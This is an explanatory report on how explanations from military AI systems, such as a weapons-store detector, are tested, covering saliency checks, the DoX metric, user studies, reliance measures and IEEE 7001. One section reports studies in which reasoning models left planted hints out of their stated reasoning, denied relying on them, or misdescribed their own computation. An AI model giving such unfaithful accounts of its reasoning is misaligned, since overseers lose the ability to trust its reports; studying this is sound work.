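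Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. In the detector that needs only trucks or a gate, removing the trucks leaves the score at 0.87, so a method that removes one feature at a time gives the trucks no importance. SHAP gives them 0.375, because they add 0.75 if they are added before the gate and nothing if they are added after it. The first result means that the recommendation would stand without the trucks. The second divides the credit fairly between two signs that have the same effect. An officer who has just learned that the trucks belong to the mill needs the first result, and could easily misread the second to mean that the score would fall by 0.375 without the trucks.

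Agreement between methods is also weak evidence if they share a fault. Two tools that both cover parts of the image with black squares may both be measuring the network's reaction to the squares themselves.

### Sanity checks that randomise the model

A heat map is supposed to reflect what the network has learned. One way to test this is to destroy the learning. The tester replaces the network's weights with random numbers and makes the heat map again:

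$$r = \text{sim}\big(E(f,x),\,E(f_{\text{rand}},x)\big)$$

$E(f,x)$ is the heat map for image $x$ from the trained network, and $E(f_{\text{rand}},x)$ is the map from the randomised one. The similarity measure might be a rank correlation, which is 1 when both maps rank the squares in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. A random network can't recognise a weapons store, so a result near 1 means that the map hardly depends on anything the network learned.

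*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which had mixed results. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced much the same maps after randomisation, while plain gradient maps and ordinary Grad-CAM changed as they should. Schuster and Boge conclude from the experiment that most saliency maps fail, which goes further than these results. Because the results differed by method, a buyer has reason to ask which one a product uses.

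Saliency maps that barely change under randomisation often just trace the edges in a picture. They can look convincing because the objects people expect to matter, such as trucks and gates, have sharp edges.

An edge-tracing map of the weapons store could pass the deletion test by luck. It would mark the trucks because of their outlines, and if the network happened to rely on the trucks, masking them would still lower the score by 0.56. The same method would produce a wrong map of the next building, where the network reacts to a smooth patch of disturbed earth. Deletion checks one explanation, while randomisation checks the method that made it, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other.

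Even tests meant to measure the same property can conflict. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett and colleagues found that fidelity metrics for heat maps were statistically unreliable and inconsistent with one another. A developer who is free to choose the metric can therefore often find one that gives a favourable result. Schuster and Boge cite a similar complaint that, in published comparisons, developers define the property their own method optimises and then judge other methods by it.

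### The 2025 criteria for robust explanations

Schuster and Boge try to turn these scattered checks into a general standard. They start with each method on its own. A robust method should give similar explanations for similar cases and distinct explanations for distinct cases:

$$d'(z_i,z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(E(z_i),E(z_j)\big) < \delta$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(E(z_i),E(z_j)\big) > \delta'$$

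Each $z$ is an input paired with the model's output for it, $d'$ measures how different two cases are, and $d$ measures how different their explanations are. The remaining symbols are tolerances. Similar rules apply to explanations of whole models, so two almost identical networks should get almost identical explanations.

Only methods that meet these conditions go on to the next stage, which compares them with one another:

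$$d\big(E(z),\,\phi(\hat{E}(z))\big) < \varepsilon$$

Here $E$ and $\hat{E}$ are two methods with the same goal, and $\phi$ converts the second method's result into the format of the first. For example, Shap-CAM can turn SHAP values into a heat map. The methods must also disagree when they explain different cases, because methods that agree about everything may agree for the wrong reason. The order of the stages matters, since several unreliable methods can agree by chance.

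Popular methods have failed each part of this standard, according to the studies Schuster and Boge collect:

| Requirement | Reported failures |
|---|---|
| Similar cases get similar explanations | Several saliency maps changed after a constant shift in the input. In a comparison of many methods, none fully met the requirement, though gradient-based methods did better than those that treat the model as a black box. |
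| Distinct cases get distinct explanations | Saliency maps stayed much the same after randomisation. In a case from Cynthia Rudin, very similar maps explained two radically different predictions. |
| Different methods agree | SHAP and LIME rarely agreed in some studies. |

In Rudin's example, the heat maps showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in an image of a dog were nearly the same. If a heat map for the label "weapons store" would look the same for the label "clinic", it gives the staff no reason to prefer one label over the other.

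The second requirement is too strict if taken literally. Two weapons stores in different towns may look quite different and still both get high scores because of trucks at night. Schuster and Boge allow for this with a weaker version that lets distinct cases share an explanation, as long as this doesn't happen too often.

The criteria also leave all tolerances to be set for each context. An engineer applying them to drone footage must decide how alike two images have to be to count as similar, and how far two heat maps may differ. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments. It presents the criteria as necessary for trusting an explanation but does not claim they are sufficient, since methods can be perfectly consistent and all wrong. Nobody has yet measured how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with being right, so for now they are better suited to rejecting methods than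 to approving them.

### The Degree of Explainability

All the tests so far require access to the model, or at least the ability to run it repeatedly, but the Degree of Explainability (DoX) needs only the text of an explanation. Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *An objective metric for Explainable AI*, base it on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining something means answering questions about it. A text's score rises with the number of basic questions it can answer about its subject and how fully it answers them.

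These basic questions are called archetypal questions. The main ones are "what", "who", "how", "where", "when", "which", "whose" and "why". Sovrano and Vitali add more specific ones from linguistics, such as "what is the reason" and "instead of what". A tester lists the aspects of the subject that the text should explain, and the software combines each aspect with each archetypal question to produce questions such as "Why the trucks?"

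The software then splits the text into short clauses, called details. A language model converts every detail and every question into a list of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists gives the detail's relevance to the question, normally between 0 and 1. The software discards details that nearly repeat one another and ignores any relevance below a threshold $t$, which Sovrano and Vitali set at 0.15 in their experiments. For each aspect $a$ and question $q$, it adds up what remains:

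$$P_{a,q} = \sum_{d \in D_a,\; p(d,q_a)\ge t} p(d,q_a)$$

$D_a$ is the set of details about that aspect, and $p(d,q_a)$ is the relevance of detail $d$ to the question. The average DoX is the mean of these totals over all aspects $A$ and all questions $Q$:

$$\text{average DoX} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|A|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{a \in A} P_{a,q}$$

For example, a two-sentence explanation of the weapons store might read, "The building scored 0.87 because heavy trucks came at night. The drone filmed the trucks on Tuesday." The tester wants it to explain three aspects: the score, the trucks and the limits of testing. To keep the calculation short, this example uses only two questions, "why" and "when". The relevance values are invented.

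| Aspect | "Why" | "When" |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 0.8 from the first sentence | 0 (the first sentence has 0.1, below the threshold) |
| The trucks | 0.4 from the first sentence | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 from both sentences |
| Limits of testing | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over three aspects | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The average DoX is $(0.40 + 0.30)/2 = 0.35$. The zeros in the third row are probably more useful than that average, because they show that the explanation omits the limits of testing. A headquarters could use DoX this way to find gaps in a manufacturer's documents.

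If the network had really reacted to a caption in the corner of the footage, the explanation would be false but its DoX would still be 0.35, because the calculation does not involve the network. Sovrano and Vitali assume that the information is correct, and say that DoX should always accompany other metrics that check correctness.

Since the score is a sum, longer explanations also tend to score higher. Adding "The drone filmed the gate and the trucks again on Wednesday" would raise the score, unless the software discarded the sentence as a repeat, but a commander with four minutes might be worse off with the longer explanation.

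### How well does DoX work?

Sovrano and Vitali tested DoX on two systems, one that uses a neural network to decide on loan applications and one that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease. They paired each with a standard explanation tool and computed the average DoX of the system's output with and without the explanation. They repeated this with two language models for scoring relevance.

| System | Relevance model | Without explanation | With explanation |
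|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | MiniLM | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Loan approval | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Heart disease | MiniLM | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.24 | 0.61 |

The score rose every time, but the test was easy. The researchers' list of aspects included some that only the explanation tool could supply, such as the importance of each factor in the loan decision. Outputs without that information covered less than half of the list, so they were almost certain to score lower.

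Another doubt is that MiniLM may have been measuring whether the text was on the right topic more than whether it answered the question. It scored the full loan explanation at 0.84 for "why", but also at 0.78 for "where" and 0.77 for "whose", although an explanation of a loan decision should contain little that answers either. The Universal Sentence Encoder separated the questions better, but it scored "why" at only 0.41, below "where" at 0.51.

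The score also depends on the threshold. In an example about aspirin, Sovrano and Vitali use a threshold of 0.5 and get a score of 0.525. With the threshold of 0.15 from their experiments, the same relevance values would give 0.70. A minimum score for approving an explanation would therefore mean little unless the relevance model, the threshold and the list of aspects were also fixed.

Their second experiment compared DoX with the quiz results of more than 190 people who had used versions of the two systems, and higher DoX went with better results. For the loan system, the fuller version added 58 web pages, mostly about credit scores. The basic version didn't answer five of the seven quiz questions, including one that asked for an example of a "hard inquiry" (a type of credit check). This suggests that DoX can detect whether a text contains the answers people will need, but DoX doesn't test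 whether the text is faithful to the model.

Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation*, later used DoX to assess how Amazon, Google and four other online platforms explain their rankings, as EU law requires. They compared automated scores with the judgments of three legal experts and more than 130 other people, and describe the tools as promising stand-ins for human assessment. Their checklist originally covered whether a platform had disclosed "all the main parameters", following the European Commission's guidelines. They dropped the word "all" because no platform stated that its list was complete, which caused problems for the automated scoring. Software that reads only the explanation cannot detect what it leaves out, and for a targeting staff the missing item may be the mill.

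*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), by the European Defence Agency's TAID Working Group, nevertheless gives DoX as its metric for explainability.

### Do language models' stated reasons match what drove their answers?

A language model can write a fluent explanation of its own answer, and that text might get a high DoX whether or not it is faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the stated reasons mention the change.

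Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint:

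$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hint}}$$

They also corrected for answers that would have switched by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and apparent care don't show that an account is faithful.

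Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem using ordinary questions with no planted hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This was much rarer, at about 13% for GPT-4o mini and well under 1% for several stronger models.

Asking a model directly about its reasons may not reveal them. Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, questioned models about unusual content in their prompts. The models gave replies denying that they had relied on hints, even though the experiments showed the hints had affected their answers.

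Researchers can sometimes compare the method a model says it used with the computation it performed. Another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation was easy to follow, but the explanation didn't match the calculation the researchers had traced.

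In 2025, however, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. The written reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. A one-line hint can change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning, but these models usually wrote out the steps of a long calculation. Most of these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better or worse.

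In a headquarters, the dangerous influences on a model's answers are probably short ones, such as a line in the file saying "the commander believes this is a weapons store", which the model can use without any calculation. The staff could test for that line's influence by running 200 practice files with and without it. If the line changed 40 answers and the model's stated reasons mentioned it in 10 of them, the faithfulness would be 25%. But the staff should worry first about the 40 changed answers, which they could count without reading the model's reasons.

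## How is an explanation tested on the people who use it?

A heat map can pass the deletion and randomisation tests and still be useless to an analyst who can't tell what the highlighted patch means. To find out whether an explanation is useful, researchers have to give it to people and record what those people understand and decide.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) set out measures for testing explanations on users, with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They hypothesize that a good explanation satisfies users and gives them an accurate mental model, which is their understanding of how the system works. Users with an accurate mental model should then trust the system when it deserves trust, and so make better decisions with it. Any of these steps could fail, so each needs its own measure.

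### The goodness checklist and the satisfaction scale

The goodness checklist is a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation has enough detail, helps the reader use the system and shows how accurate the system is. Researchers who did not build the system fill it in. The checklist takes little effort and can catch an obvious gap before any officer sees the explanation. For example, "Probable weapons store, because of heavy trucks at night" would fail the question about accuracy. But the researchers are not doing the commander's job under the commander's four-minute limit, and they could easily pass a clear explanation that is false.

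On the satisfaction scale, people who have used the system rate eight statements from 1 to 5, including "I understand how the system works" and "this explanation lets me judge when I should trust it". Unlike the checklist, the scale can show that an explanation confuses its readers or doesn't help with their work. But it measures whether people feel they understand the system, and they may be wrong about that.

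The evidence behind the scale is also rather thin. Hoffman and colleagues had 35 people at a research meeting judge whether each item belonged on it. Then eight students and junior researchers used it to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, an only marginally significant difference. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and mistakes, so they should have been easy to tell from the good ones. A targeting staff needs to tell a faithful explanation from an equally fluent false one, and this experiment did not test that.

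### The user's mental model

People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems, so researchers also give them tasks. In a prediction task, users see new cases and say what the system will do, how confident they are and why. For example, an analyst might see a building with a guarded gate and no trucks. The simple weapons-store detector gives such a building a score of 0.38. An analyst who understands the detector would therefore expect a low score, while one who thinks it recognises weapons might expect a high one.

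Other tasks include finding mistakes that researchers planted in an explanation and drawing a diagram of how the system works. Researchers can also compare a user's account with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts in an expert explanation of cruise control, so a user's account that mentioned six of them would be 60% complete by that measure.

People who do well on one of these tasks don't always do well on another. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which operators ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or mistaken understanding of it. They therefore recommend using more than one task. Even a perfect result would show only that the analyst understands the software, because an analyst could predict every score correctly without knowing which buildings hold weapons.

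### Trust and joint performance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. The shortest has two questions, on whether people trust the system and whether they are prepared to rely on it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement during an experiment, because trust can change quickly. For example, a user who sees an image classifier make a mistake no human would make might then doubt everything it produces, including the answers it gets right.

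A single trust score doesn't show when people trust the system. An officer who trusts the detector completely in clear weather and not at all in dust could get the same middling score as one who half trusts it in all weather. The first officer is probably using it much better.

Joint performance is how well the person and the system do the task together. Researchers can compare it with the performance of people who use the same system without explanations. This measure comes closest to what armed forces care about, but it requires cases with known answers and doesn't by itself show why people did better or worse.

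Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that perhaps the most powerful test is how easily people can be persuaded to adopt a system. That seems a poor test for targeting software. They concede that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations. The Maven Smart System has 100,000 users, so it would score very well on adoption regardless of the quality of its explanations.

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, propose judging explanations by what people do with them. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about a mock AI system and listed 60 actions that relied on 12 kinds of information. These included clicks on the screen, phone calls and changes of mind. For the weapons store, a tester could record whether the line about trucks led anyone to open the footage or call the analyst. The interviews show what people say they would do, but not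 whether those actions would improve their decisions.

None of these measures comes with a threshold for what counts as sufficient. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate would be worrying for a carpal tunnel surgeon but miraculous for a spinal surgeon. They conclude that such thresholds "come from policy".

### The DARPA programme

The largest attempt to use these measures was the Explainable AI programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. DARPA announced the programme in 2016 and began it in May 2017. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its aim as systems that users can "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". They write that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps people, so establishing it requires experiments with people,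 although measuring explainability automatically would be convenient.

Eleven teams built explainable systems, and Hoffman's institute led a twelfth team that studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. The programme covered data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, an analyst decides which of a system's findings to report. One illustration shows a system labelling footage "Two trucks performing a loading activity". In autonomy, an operator reviews what an autonomous vehicle did on earlier missions and decides which future missions to give it.

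The evaluation plan had people perform a task under four conditions:

- with the explainable system, but with its explanations switched off;
- with the same system and all its explanations;
- with the same system and only some of its explanations;
- with a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself.

Comparing the system with and without its explanations shows what the explanations contribute. Comparing it with an ordinary system shows whether the team gave up accuracy to make its system explainable. Teams measured satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust, and a system earned extra credit for helping users correct its errors. However, each team chose its own test problem, so one team might have got better results than another only because its problem was easier.

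Matt Turek of DARPA summarised the user studies in a 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He reported that about 12,700 people took part, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help, and they helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The mental effort of interpreting explanations could make performance worse.

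These lessons apply fairly well to the weapons store case, since an explanation is most valuable there when the system has mistaken a mill for a target. But the briefing gives no effect sizes for these lessons, and the evaluation report it cites dates from May 2019, halfway through the programme.

In one study in the briefing, radiologists saw examples meant to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. The examples therefore worked as a guide to the algorithm, but a doctor also has to know when the algorithm is wrong.

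In *Managing Expectations*, Mohan (2022) argues from the finding about mental effort that military users need training, and that an explainable system would serve no purpose without it. She also notes that several countries had announced work on explainable military AI, but she found no examples of anyone monitoring its progress.

### How many papers test their explanations on people?

DARPA's emphasis on human experiments does not seem to have become normal practice. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They looked for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning". They then kept only the papers that also used a phrase such as "human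 evaluation" or "user feedback", and three people scored each one.

| Stage | Papers | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI papers found | 18,254 | 100% |
| Title or abstract mentions testing with people | 253 | 1.39% |
| On topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Tested the explanation with people | 128 | 0.70% |

Even among the 237 on-topic papers that used such phrases, 109 reported no test with people. Some claimed that a system explainable by design didn't need one.

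The title claims more than the search can support. Suh and colleagues checked only the 253 papers that used one of their phrases, and counted all the others as having no human test. Their search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment, so they probably missed many such experiments. Smaller surveys they cite found much higher rates, with user evaluations in one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences and in 8 of 25 papers on a narrower topic. The true share is therefore probably well above 0.7%, though still a minority. Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

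The tests were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many used college students to evaluate tools for pilots, doctors or security experts, and some relied on two or three experts. Some only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an explanation full of obvious mistakes.

### Appropriate reliance in 100 cases

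Measuring appropriate reliance shows whether people can use an explanation to catch errors, whereas asking them whether the explanation is good does not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. People over-rely on a system when they accept incorrect advice, and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice.

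In this invented test, a system labels 100 buildings as weapons stores, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Staff officers accept or reject each label, first with no explanations, then with useful ones, and then with explanations that are merely persuasive.

| | No explanations | Useful explanations | Persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, of 80 | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| Wrong labels accepted, of 20 | 14 | 8 | 18 |
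| Wrong labels rejected, of 20 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 82 | 86 | 81 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 7.5% | 1.25% |

A decision is correct when an officer accepts a right label or rejects a wrong one. With useful explanations, officers make $74 + 12 = 86$ correct decisions. They wrongly reject two more real weapons stores than they did without explanations, but they catch six more wrong labels. With persuasive explanations, they make 81 correct decisions, one more than if they had accepted every label.

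The total number of correct decisions understates the harm of persuasive explanations. It falls by only one, from 82 to 81, but the number of wrong labels accepted rises from 14 to 18. If each acceptance led to a strike, the force would hit three more real weapons stores, but also four more buildings that held no weapons. A single accuracy figure does not show this trade-off, and whether the trade-off is acceptable is a legal and moral question.

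The total also depends on how often the system is right. The next table assumes that officers keep accepting the same shares of right and wrong labels.

| System is right in | No explanations | Useful explanations | Persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 cases | 62.5 correct | 76.3 correct | 54.4 correct |
| 80 of 100 cases | 82.0 correct | 86.0 correct | 81.0 correct |
| 95 of 100 cases | 91.8 correct | 90.9 correct | 94.3 correct |

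When a system is right 95% of the time, officers given persuasive explanations score best because they do well by accepting nearly every label, even though they would still accept 90% of the wrong ones. A manufacturer could therefore make a persuasive explanation look good by testing it mostly on easy cases. Testers should report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, along with how often the system was right.

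In practice, the acceptance rates would probably change too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research that found people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

### Deciding before and after the advice

The table doesn't show whether an officer who accepted a wrong label had been misled by it or would have made the same mistake alone. To find out, most recent studies ask people to decide before they see the advice and then let them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use both decisions:

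$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, then switched to right advice}}{\text{wrong at first, and the advice was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right at first, and kept to it against wrong advice}}{\text{right at first, and the advice was wrong}}$$

Suppose that the officers, working alone, recognise 60 of the 80 real weapons stores and correctly dismiss 15 of the other 20 buildings, and that they never change an answer that the system agrees with.

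| | No explanations | Useful explanations | Persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 16/20 = 0.80 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| Relative self-reliance | 6/15 = 0.40 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 2/15 = 0.13 |

When the explanations are persuasive, the officers abandon 13 of the 15 correct judgments that conflict with the system, which is a worrying result for a targeting staff.

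In this method, people decide before they see the system's answer, but real staff often see the answer first. Deciding first may make people more careful than they would be at work, so the experiment could underestimate over-reliance.

### Why satisfaction and trust can rise while decisions get worse

The persuasive explanations in the example might all resemble "Vehicle activity and a guarded entrance are consistent with munitions storage," which sounds as sensible for a mill as for a weapons store. The officer gets a plausible reason every time, feels well informed and gives the explanations 5 out of 5. Having agreed with 97 of the 100 labels, the officer would probably also report a lot of trust in the system. Nothing in the test would change that impression unless someone revealed the true answers.

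A useful explanation can be less pleasant to read. An officer who reads "Mainly because of heavy trucks at night. Without the trucks, 0.38" has something to check and a reason to doubt the label. Officers who keep finding weak evidence may well trust the system less and rate its explanations lower, even though they are making better decisions.

Real experiments have produced similar mismatches. In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, the people who made the fewest mistakes also reported the least trust. In a 2023 monograph from the US National Intelligence University, experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations. But self-described experts engaged with the more sophisticated algorithms only grudgingly, and a satisfaction survey of those experts might have led a buyer to reject the tool that helped them.

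Satisfaction is still worth measuring, although a high rating is not a reason to approve an explanation. People may stop reading explanations they dislike, so a very low rating is a good reason to fix the explanation.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Explanations have had mixed results in recent experiments. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's actual decisions. They list feature attribution and example-based explanations among the methods that did not affect it. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before accepting advice, had a positive effect, as did offering a second opinion. Several studies also found that explanations increased over-reliance.

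Text explanations may be particularly risky. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people believed long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. As a possible remedy, it tests showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low and the user might otherwise reject good advice. A headquarters that uses language models has the same problem, since the models can easily produce a fluent paragraph in favour of a strike.

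Displaying the system's confidence might work better than text explanations. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which displayed confidence levels significantly improved how well people matched their reliance to the system's accuracy, while text explanations did not. But Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the methods that had no effect. Differences between the systems may partly explain the conflicting results, since a confidence score can guide people well only if it is calibrated.

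Military evidence is much scarcer. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the conditions or still being tested.

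Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians. Cadets did so in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't. The description made almost no difference to civilians, who changed their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to over-reliance and better at matching their trust to the adviser's quality.

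The experiment tested the effect of a kind of information that commanders need, which is whether anyone has tested the system in conditions like today's. It did not vary explanations of individual answers. It suggests that one line about testing can influence military users, so that line has to be true. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other, but cadets still followed it more often.

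### Do results from students and civilians carry over?

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and seven studies used a simulated AI system. Officers have training, responsibility for the outcome and often information that the system lacks. It isn't clear whether these differences mean that officers would gain more or less from explanations than novices do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, found that explanations could help novices in particular, which suggests that experienced officers would gain less. But the National Intelligence University's result suggests that experienced people can gain as well.

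The West Point comparison shows why researchers shouldn't assume that civilians can stand in for military users. An experiment with only the civilians would have suggested that telling people about a system's testing is pointless. But military training may not explain the difference. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, about the same as guessing. People who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The cadets also knew more about AI, and they took part in 2025, three years after the civilians.

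Cadets are also an imperfect substitute for officers. They are students, and their reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of the points in a course. Officers reviewing a real strike have much more reason to be careful, but they may also be exhausted, short of time and reluctant to contradict a superior who wants the target approved.

Civilian experiments are most useful for exposing bad measures. If satisfaction fails to track good decisions among students, a manufacturer who offers officers' satisfaction ratings should have to show that those ratings track good decisions by officers. The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. If over-reliance fell from 70% to 40% among students, a headquarters still couldn't predict from that how many mistakes its own staff would catch. To find out, it could hide 20 false weapons stores among 100 practice nominations and give staff as long to review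 each one as they would have for a real nomination.

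## What do existing standards and military policies require?

No existing standard or military policy appears to require a headquarters to run a test like that on its own staff. Several do call for military AI that people can explain, understand or trace, and a buyer could try to hold a manufacturer to them. But if the two disagreed about whether the heat map of the weapons store was good enough, a document could settle the matter only if it specified who will use the heat map, and the metric, threshold and test for judging it. If it only calls for systems to be "appropriately understandable", the manufacturer can claim to have complied and the buyer can't show otherwise.

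The documents also differ in legal force. Engineering standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. A Pentagon directive binds the department's people, but the department's leaders can change it or waive parts of it. Treaties bind the states that have joined them.

### IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Its purpose is to set out "measurable, testable levels of transparency" (AI Standards Hub). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft in detail. IEEE approved the final version in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The published standard kept the draft's five groups of people and has five levels for each (IEEE SA, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*). The definitions below are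 the draft's short versions for robots. The final wording may differ, so anyone writing a contract should work from the published text, which IEEE provides for free.

The draft defines autonomous systems broadly enough to include software that recommends loans or diagnoses diseases. It would therefore cover the weapons-store detector, even though a person decides whether to strike.

The five groups are users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that anyone can achieve). An assessor checks whether the feature that a level requires is present.

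| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions, with dates and times |
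| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

For the weapons store, a level 3 function could show an officer that the score depends mainly on heavy trucks at night. At level 4, the officer could ask what the score would be without the trucks and get the answer 0.38. The user levels don't build on one another, so a designer could supply the "why" function without writing a manual. The investigator levels are cumulative, so a system at level 4 must also have everything from the first three.

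The standard has only one group for users, which includes both a commander with four minutes and a targeting officer with forty. The targeting officer might learn a good deal from exploring a simulation, but the commander has no time to do so.

The investigator levels match much of what an inquiry needs. A level 2 log would include the commander's approval, because approval is a user command. But the short definitions don't mention the model version or the exact explanation on each person's screen. If the log recorded "trucks 2.4, gate 1.5" while the commander's tablet displayed only "0.87", an investigator with a perfect level 4 log might conclude that the commander had known about the trucks.

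Members of the working group also disagreed about whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an explanation, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and may be wrong. A neural network's logged "reasons" would come from a post-hoc tool, so the log would record any mistake the tool made in explaining a strike.

For the other groups, the requirements concern documents and conduct more than explanations of individual outputs. Certifiers start with evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system, and at higher levels may need source code and details of the training data. For lawyers, the first four levels cover quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails. For the public, the first requirement is that a machine should identify itself as a machine, which suits a robot toy better than a reconnaissance drone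 meant to go unnoticed.

### How little it takes to comply with IEEE 7001

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A weapons-store detector with a user manual but no log would comply. If each of the five groups can get any result from 0 to 5, all but one of the $6^5 = 7776$ possible sets of results comply.

Winfield and colleagues write that a simple claim of compliance would be misleading, and want manufacturers to state the level for every group. They also expect an ethical risk assessment to guide the choice of levels, with higher ones for systems that could endanger lives. In one of their examples, a fictional company specifying a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals sets level 3 for accident investigators. It records that levels 4 and 5 are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. A military buyer who had to record a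 similar justification for a targeting system might find it hard to defend stopping at level 3.

The standard therefore provides a scale, and the buyer chooses which level to require. It measures whether an explanation is available, not whether it is good. The draft defines transparency as information that is "honest" and relevant to the causes of a decision, so a false heat map shouldn't count. But it sets no fidelity score, and an assessor who only confirmed that the "why" function worked would not find out that its answers were false. The draft also doesn't require anyone to test whether users decide better with the function than without it, although Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

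This weakness has probably grown since 2021, when most robots could not meet levels 3 and 4 for users. A manufacturer can now connect a language model to almost any system and get fluent answers to "why" and "what if" questions, but those answers may not match what the system computed.

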